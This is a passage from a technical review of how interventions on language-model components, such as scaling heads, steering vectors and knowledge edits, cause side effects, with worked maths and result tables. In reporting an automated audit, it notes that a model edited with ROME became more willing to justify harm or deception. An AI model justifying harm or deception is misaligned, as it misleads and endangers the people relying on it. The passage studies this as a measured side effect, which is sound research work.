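Only 10 of the 60 cells contain a "yes". Four studies tested unrelated facts, two used a general benchmark, two tracked previously correct answers, one tested facts with the same relation, and one measured perplexity or KL on ordinary text. Six of the twelve studies measured none of these side effects, and the inference-time intervention study measured three, the most of any. A stricter count would exclude back-patching's 100% and Lancet's PDTB score, leaving eight.

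Damage to facts that share a relation with the repaired fact is among the least measured side effects, although it is the most likely. In this sample, only Dai and colleagues measured it, and they found that rewriting even random neurons disturbed these facts more than others.

These counts describe twelve papers and are not an estimate for the whole field. The sample leans towards well-known work, and ten of the twelve papers date from 2021 to 2024, so checks for side effects may be more common in newer or less prominent papers. If a row is empty, readers can't tell from the paper whether the repair did damage.

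### Why the gaps exist

Many of these papers use the repair to test an explanation of a mechanism. Five present it mainly as a way to improve models: inference-time intervention, CREME, Lancet, Jin and colleagues' head removal, and the fine-tuning by Yu, Cao and colleagues. Four of those five ran at least one check for side effects. Of the other seven, only Dai and colleagues and *Hopping Too Late* did. The division is rough, but it suggests that researchers check for side effects more often when they expect someone to use the repair.

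A reasonable defence is that when a researcher doubles a head's output to find out whether the head carries the right answer, nobody needs to use the doubled model afterwards. Zeroing a component is a standard experiment, and it would be a mistake to reject it because the model gets worse at arithmetic.

I think reporting only the fix rate is defensible when it is used just to show that a component affects the answer. This mostly applies to back-patching, whose successes suggest that the early layers hold knowledge that the later ones lack, whether or not the method is practical. Reporting only the fix rate is harder to defend where *Hopping Too Late* mentions "significant gains" from choosing the right layers and contrasts back-patching with knowledge editing, which can disrupt a model. No one has measured how often back-patching between a fixed pair of layers breaks correct answers, so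 that contrast is a guess.

A repair used only for diagnosis still needs a check for side effects if the diagnosis claims that a component is specific to one kind of fact. Suppose doubling an attention head's output fixes a third of a model's errors about capitals, and someone concludes that the head recalls capitals. A head that pushes every answer towards famous cities could produce the same fix rate. Telling the two apart requires testing the repair on prompts that need a different kind of answer.

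The attention heads that Ortu and colleagues studied seemed to favour facts over falsehoods. Campregher and colleagues then put true statements in the prompt and found that strengthening the heads suppressed those too. This finding changed both the account of what the heads do and the practical value of the repair.

Some side effects went unmeasured for a more practical reason. Wang and colleagues' two-hop repair uses different neurons for each question, back-patching uses a different pair of layers for each question, and CREME makes a separate edit for each error. None of these methods produces a single repaired model that could be tested on a general benchmark or on predicting ordinary text. Researchers can still apply one question's repair to other questions and count the correct answers it breaks. Wang and colleagues could have done this by amplifying neurons on questions the model already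 got right.

Data collection also affects which side effects repair studies measure. A study of errors naturally starts by collecting prompts the model gets wrong, which excludes the prompts it gets right before any repair is made. CounterFact's ready-made neighbouring prompts are suited to edits, so researchers studying repairs would have to build their own.

Computing time is a weak reason to skip measuring the side effects of repairs that stay on all the time. Measuring perplexity on a few hundred thousand words takes little computing time compared with the search for the components, which took Wang and colleagues 96 GPU-hours per model.

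### What recent surveys ask for

Two surveys from 2026 suggest standards for this kind of work. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review more than 200 papers that use knowledge of a model's internals to change its behaviour. They call measuring unintended consequences "a first-class requirement" and propose a minimum set of tests.

| Goal | Main score | Side-effect check |
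|---|---|---|
| Better mathematical reasoning | accuracy, share of words that signal reflection | general abilities |
| Safety | refusal rate, attack success rate | refusal of harmless requests |
| Changed knowledge | edit success rate | locality, fluency |

For knowledge, the proposal suggests CounterFact and zsRE. Using them would improve on most of the twelve studies, but both benchmarks have the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues and others found, and both assume that an edit targets one fact. The proposal has no row for repairs, and its knowledge row doesn't require a break rate or a general benchmark.

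The survey also rates side effects by type of intervention. It rates them "moderate" for scaling or zeroing components and for adding vectors, and "low" for training a chosen subset of weights, on the grounds that such training often includes a loss term that protects other behaviour. These ratings are the authors' judgements from the literature, not measurements on a common test, and they can't be very firm because repair studies left so many side effects unmeasured.

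According to the survey, Gao and colleagues showed that suppressing H-neurons reduced hallucinations "without broadly affecting other capabilities". However, they reported no test of other capabilities that could support this claim.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research for AI safety, propose five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's internals:

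- attribution faithfulness, or whether a component's importance score matches its measured effect
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the components account for
- stability across random seeds, settings and rewordings
- causal validity, or whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people to predict or debug the model

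Side effects come under causal validity. Let $s(S, B)$ be the average change in a behaviour $B$ when one intervenes on components $S$. Then

$$\text{Specificity}(S, B) = \frac{|s(S, B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S, B')|}$$

where the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. For example, if a repair moves the target by 6 points and three controls by 1 point each, its specificity is 6/9, or 0.67.

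This ratio is not enough on its own to evaluate a repair. If doubling the repair's strength doubles every effect, to 12 points on the target and 2 points on each control, the specificity is still 0.67 although the damage is twice as large. The ratio can also hide damage because $s$ averages the changes on a control before taking the absolute value, so fixes and breaks can cancel. A repair that breaks 10% of the answers about currencies and fixes an equal number appears to have no effect on currencies.

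The review's other recommendations would help more. It recommends that researchers compare their components with random ones of matched size, and report failures and unfavourable scores along with good ones. Random neurons fixed 17.8% of Llama 2's errors in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so this comparison can change how one reads a result. For methods that add a vector, the review lists side-effect analysis as a priority but doesn't prescribe a test.

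### An automated search for unexpected changes

Every check so far requires someone to guess in advance where the damage will be. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a search that doesn't. It compares an original model with a modified one in four steps:

1. Both models write free-form replies to the same prompts, which the method groups by topic.
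2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes down a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. A second language model receives the hypothesis and new replies, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each reply fits the description of one model or the other.
4. A statistical test keeps only the hypotheses that help to tell the models apart, with a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

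Pope and colleagues tested the search by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. They tried 36 personas, and the search identified the persona in every run. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the search found no confirmed differences in 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, but it did find some on prompts about people and other named subjects.

They then made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, all based on zsRE questions. The table gives the number of groups with a confirmed difference, averaged over three runs.

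| Prompts | Groups | Confirmed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (personality and values) | 135 | 41 |
| BOLD (text openings that may elicit stereotypes) | 50 | 37 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 13 |

After ten edits, each meant to change one fact, the model often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union and presented entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so spillover from the edits is a likely cause. The model also tended to turn ordinary questions into formal assessments and was more willing to justify harm or deception. The usual score for the personality prompts, based on the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the next word, showed almost no change.

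These differences are fairly subtle and not necessarily damage. Given one reply from each model, the judge ranked them correctly about 63% to 71% of the time, where 50% is chance. Each hypothesis tends to combine several traits, so a confirmed hypothesis may still be wrong in some details. A search that samples typical replies can also miss rare failures.

The search costs only about 9 cents per hypothesis, or roughly $18 for all 200 groups. Pope and colleagues tested it on editing, forgetting and a form of retraining, but not on any component-level repair. It needs one modified model to compare with the original, so it would suit inference-time intervention or the suppression of H-neurons, but not back-patching until someone chooses a fixed pair of layers.

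## Why repairs spill over, and how strength and targeting change the damage

Pope and colleagues' search finds damage after it has happened. Predicting damage requires knowing its cause, which is not the same in all the cases so far.

### Where the damage comes from

Some components serve many facts. Dai and colleagues found neurons shared by several facts of the same relation, but neurons can also be shared across relations. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off neurons tied to one relation lowered accuracy on some relations that had little to do with it and raised accuracy on others, apparently because the neurons had been interfering there. An average over all relations would hide most of these gains and losses.

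Some components are shared across tasks more than others. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, removed each of the 336 heads in a small Qwen2.5 model in turn to find the eight that matter most when the model has to follow a passage that contradicts its memory. Removing all eight reversed the model's preference on 84% of such questions but on fewer than 1% of matched recall questions. The heads that matter most for recall were less specialised. Removing them caused a drop of 6.8 logits on the recall questions and 1.9 on the passage questions.

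A component's function can also be broader than its diagnosis suggested. The clearest example is copy suppression in GPT-2, which affects true statements as well as false ones. A more precise search would not have prevented the damage, because the search found the right heads and the only error was in interpreting what they do.

In other cases, several interchangeable parts carry the same signal. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where suppressing either neuron barely changes the prediction but suppressing both lowers it sharply. The H-neurons in Gemma also had near-duplicates that the search left out. A researcher who changes a few such neurons will see little effect and be tempted to change more of them or make larger changes.

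### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components often partly compensate by changing their output. This is called *self-repair*. It tends to preserve whatever answer the model was about to give, and it does not correct wrong answers.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested how a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla compensates for a disrupted layer, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the top answer's lost logit. A later attention layer contributed more, and the late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less.

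*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. An early component adds $x$ to the logit of the right answer, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Zeroing the early component also removes the later one's subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. When Rushing and Nanda removed single heads in several models on ordinary text, the compensation was partial on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the right word's logit.

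Part of this effect comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the scale drops to some $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $z$ is the right word's logit (measured from the average word) and $\Delta f$ the change in the head's direct contribution, then with no other response

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta f$$

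Suppose $z$ is 15, the head contributed 0.2, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second about −0.20, so the logit rises by 0.10 although the head was helping. Judged by the right answer's logit, zeroing this head would look like a small repair. But the rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it cannot move a word from second place to first, and a fix rate would not count it as a repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, and warn against treating that figure as precise.

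Some researchers doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that later components always oppose the early one, and that ablating it merely reduces their opposition. They asked four chat models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved those neurons from their normal activation (a dose of +1) to their activation on the opposite statement (−1). For 68 of 81 later directions, the contribution to the verdict changed linearly with the dose. In 52 of the 68, it changed in the opposite direction to the neurons' contribution. They call these 52 directions *counterweights*.

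Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question and chose the 81 directions because their output weights favour or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation in their test, probably in part because swapping an activation shrinks the residual stream less than deleting a head does.

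Their dose scale also shows how crude zeroing is. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, setting it to zero is a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one. Both doses are far outside the range from −1 to +1, where the straight-line rule holds, and they point in opposite directions.

Self-repair can hide damage. In Rushing and Nanda's example, zeroing the early component causes a loss of 0.3 logits instead of 1.0 (if $x$ is 1), which may not change a single test answer. But the model now has less backup capacity. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where three heads do most of the copying of a name and eight others act as backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone hardly distinguished the backups from other heads (an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). With the three main heads already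 removed, the AUC was 0.94. Someone testing a backup head by itself could wrongly conclude that it is safe to remove.

It also means that the effects of two repairs may not add up. In the same example, removing the later component gains 0.7 logits, but it gains nothing if an earlier repair removed the first component.

When a repair amplifies a component, self-repair can hide the benefit because the opposing response grows too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. In roughly the first two thirds of these models, each layer tends to undo part of the previous layer's output. When they increased a layer's output, up to double its size, the next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion.

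They suggest this may be why steering often needs extreme strengths, though they did not test it. The pattern does not appear in GPT-2, where researchers developed several of these repairs, so a strength that works in GPT-2 may well be too weak for a newer model.

### Why damage grows faster than benefit

For a small change, the target answer's score moves in proportion to the change, while the average damage grows with its square. Suppose a repair of strength $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon s_w$ to the logit of each word $w$. The new probabilities are

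$$P_\varepsilon(w) = \frac{P(w)\, e^{\varepsilon s_w}}{\sum_v P(v)\, e^{\varepsilon s_v}}$$

Let $\bar s$ be the average of $s_w$ under the original probabilities $P$, and $V$ its variance. For small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the denominator is about $\varepsilon \bar s + \tfrac12 \varepsilon^2 V$. The right answer $y$ therefore gains

$$\log P_\varepsilon(y) - \log P(y) \approx \varepsilon\,(s_y - \bar s)$$

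and the KL divergence from the original model is

$$D = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P_\varepsilon(w)} \approx \tfrac12\, \varepsilon^2 V$$

The linear terms cancel in $D$ because the pushes above and below the average balance out, so doubling a small repair doubles the gain but quadruples the drift. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of linear approximation for the answer's score to find the layer that matters most to a prediction. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves the square law for any two steering vectors without assuming that the model is well trained.

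That assumption is necessary for the average loss on real text, which has its own linear term. The term vanishes at a training optimum if training could have made the same change. Training could scale a head by a fixed factor, because this is the same as multiplying the head's output matrix by that factor. If a slightly larger factor lowered the loss, training would already have moved the weights that way. The argument does not apply to a repair that acts only on selected prompts, and it is weaker for chat models, which were later trained on other objectives.

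*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves the square law for the loss in a simplified transformer that has learned its training data perfectly. In eleven real models, the loss on a million tokens of web text was also U-shaped around a strength of zero. At large strengths it levelled off, because the output then depends only on the steering vector, not the prompt. Measuring the damage at a high strength and scaling it down by the square would therefore underestimate the damage at a low strength.

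Gupta and Gupta took the difference between a model's average activations when it follows a passage and when it follows its memory, and added a multiple of this direction at one layer. The multiple is the strength, so 0 means no change. The direction pushes the model towards the prompt, the reverse of a repair that favours memory. It also shifts the layer's whole residual stream, not just one component.

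| Strength | KL divergence | 0.00019 × strength² | KL divergence, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.181 |

The square-law fit is almost exact, even though a strength of 40 moves the residual stream by nearly 40% of its typical length. Random directions of the same length also follow a square law, but they cause a little over half as much drift and bring no benefit.

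The benefit levels off much sooner. Without steering, the model gave the passage's answer to 64 of 137 questions. The count was 78 at strengths of 20 and 25, 80 at 30 and 77 at 40. Raising the strength from 20 to 30 gained two answers but more than doubled the drift. Recall without a passage was steady up to 25, then fell from 31.6% to 29.8% at 30 and 28.2% at 40.

This levelling off is consistent with the linear rule, because that rule describes scores, and an answer changes only when its score overtakes that of the leading word. A weak repair flips the near ties, and strengthening it flips fewer additional answers. The same applies to right answers that lead by a small margin. The square law therefore describes drift and average loss but not the break rate, which can grow in proportion to the strength of the repair.

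Scaling a component by $\alpha$ changes it by $\alpha - 1$ times its original value, so zeroing and doubling it are equally large changes in opposite directions. Whether such a change is small in effect depends on the component. Removing GPT-2's whole last MLP had a large effect, raising perplexity by 17%, as did multiplying two heads' attention to a word by 5, which lowered that word's logit by nearly 9.

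Side effects grow with the square of the push, so a repair does more damage for the same gain when a later component counteracts it. If that component cancels 70% of every push towards the right answer, a gain of 1.0 logits takes a push of 3.3. If nothing cancels the side effects, they are about 11 times as large as they would be for a push of 1.0.

### Smaller doses and narrower targets

In the invented example of "Paris" and "euro", strengthening the head by less can fix the error without collateral damage. The head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris", which trailed by 0.4 on the prompt about the capital and by 0.5 on the one about the currency. Scaling the head by 1.45 instead of doubling it therefore fixes the first answer and leaves the second unchanged. This works only because "Paris" trailed by less on the capital prompt. If the margins were reversed, any scaling factor large enough to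 fix the capital prompt would also break the currency prompt.

It is safer to set a limit on damage first and then choose the strength that gives the best result within it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend this, and Gupta and Gupta in effect did it. With a limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence, the largest strength they could accept was 20. At that strength, the model gained 14 answers and lost none, and changes on two general benchmarks were within the noise.

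The same strength can have very different effects in different models. Residual stream vectors in Llama 3.2 3B are only about a quarter as long as in Qwen, and strengths on Qwen's scale severely damaged Llama's text. The effect also depends on the layer. In a version of this Llama trained to follow its passages, subtracting the direction cut passage-following by 20 points at layer 15 and by a statistically insignificant 2 points at layer 21.

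If several components carry the same signal, the square law implies that changing all of them a little does less damage than changing one of them a lot. Moving four components by one unit each gives the same push as moving one by four units, but the damage is 4 instead of 16 if their side effects are unrelated. Near-duplicates probably have similar side effects, which would shrink this advantage. Spreading a change can also do a lot of damage, as when Li and colleagues scattered their shift over single activation values across the model and perplexity rose more than sixfold.

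Intervening at one token position is another way to narrow a repair. Attention carries information forward, so a change at every word of a long prompt passes many altered vectors to later layers. Gupta and Gupta changed only the last position. Ortu and colleagues intervened even more narrowly, scaling only the attention from the last position to one word. The modest damage in Gupta and Gupta's data is consistent with a benefit from changing one position, but a fair test would compare the same direction applied at one position and at all positions. A repair at the last position also acts on each new word the model writes, so in a long answer it is applied at almost every position.

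### Null-space constraints

AlphaEdit, the editor that avoids directions used by other facts, has a mathematical guarantee behind it. An MLP layer's output matrix $W$ turns an input vector $k$ into $Wk$. The method takes a sample of facts worth preserving and looks for the directions in which their inputs have practically no component. If the unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_r$ are perpendicular to each other and span these directions, the matrix

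$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i u_i^\top$$

keeps the part of a vector that lies along them and removes the rest. Every change to $W$ must then have the form $\Delta P$. For a preserved input, $Pk = 0$, so $(W + \Delta P)k = Wk$ and the output stays the same however large $\Delta$ is.

Suppose inputs have three coordinates, the preserved inputs use only the first two, and the fact to be edited has the input (2, 1, 1). The projection leaves (0, 0, 1), so the edit can act only through the last coordinate.

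*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments and extended them to newer models. The table shows CounterFact scores before and after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Efficacy after | Neighbourhood score before | Neighbourhood score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
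| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |

The edits succeeded in the first four models, but scores on the neighbours still fell, by 20 points in Llama 3. The guarantee covers only the sampled inputs, not neighbours outside the sample, and it holds only as far as the sampled inputs' components in the permitted directions are zero. In Gemma 2, the edits mostly failed and still did the most damage. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step after Gemma's MLPs, which the method's mathematics leaves out.

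The protection also fails as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits, all four models in the long test scored close to 50, the level of chance. Llama 3's score on the MMLU exam fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. GPT-J's efficacy had recovered to 98% by then, which Suresh and Hariharan could not explain. Zhang and colleagues saw Llama 3 collapse later, after 8,000 edits, so the limit seems to depend on the setup.

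Scaling a head by $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha - 1)W$ to its output matrix, and a repair could use the same idea by projecting that change away from the inputs the head receives on prompts the model already answers correctly. The CREME repair for two-hop questions does something similar but less strict, shrinking its correction for inputs unlike the targeted one. But if a head receives the same input for "France" whether the prompt asks for the capital or the currency, the projection removes the benefit along with the damage. The constraint can therefore help only where the component's inputs differ between prompts the model gets wrong and prompts it gets right.

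### Repairing only the answers a detector flags

In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, the strength at which a word's probability peaks varies by prompt, which suggests adjusting the strength for each prompt. The simplest way is to use full strength when a detector flags the answer as a likely error and none otherwise, which leaves unflagged answers unchanged.

Take a model that is right 90% of the time and a repair with a fix rate of 25% and a break rate of 5%. Applied to everything, the repair loses 2 points by the net-change formula. If a detector flags a share $t$ of the errors and a share $q$ of the right answers, the net change becomes

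$$(1-p)\,t f - p\,q\,b$$

When $t$ is 70% and $q$ is 10%, the gain is $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.25 - 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.013$, or 1.3 points. The table shows other cases, per 1,000 questions.

| Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Fixed | Broken | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no detector) | 100% | 25 | 45 | −2.0 |
| 70% | 10% | 17.5 | 4.5 | +1.3 |
| 77% | 23% | 19.3 | 10.4 | +0.9 |
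| 55% | 45% | 13.8 | 20.3 | −0.7 |
| 100% | 0% (perfect detector) | 25 | 0 | +2.5 |

To break even here, the detector has to flag errors at 1.8 times the rate it flags right answers. The 77% row is at the middle of the accuracy range that Gao and colleagues reported for their H-neuron classifiers, so existing detectors may be good enough on questions like those they were trained on. The 55% row is roughly what to expect on a different kind of question, judging by how poorly Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers transferred.

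This assumes that the repair fixes and breaks flagged answers at the same rates as answers in general, which is probably too optimistic. A detector is likely to flag answers the model is unsure of, and these are easier to flip in either direction. When Gupta and Gupta trained their model to follow its passages, the model's original margin between the two answers predicted fairly well which answers would change (AUROC 0.72). In the 70% and 10% case, the gain disappears if the repair breaks more than about 19% of the flagged right answers instead of 5%.

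The fix rate could be lower as well, because some flagged errors will involve facts the model never learned. With a fix rate of 10% and a break rate of 15% among flagged answers, the same detector would lose about 0.7 points. A study can avoid the assumption by measuring both rates on flagged answers only.

A poor detector can also do harm in a method that seems gentle. In the honesty experiments of *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the steering method StTP moved activations only about a third as far along the honesty direction as fixed-strength steering did. But its "honesty" boundary also caught many neutral tokens, and it was StTP that lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points.

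Detectors that read the answer's words, like those of Gao and colleagues, work only after the model has answered. The system then has to run the model again with the repair switched on. In the example, this happens for 16% of the questions.
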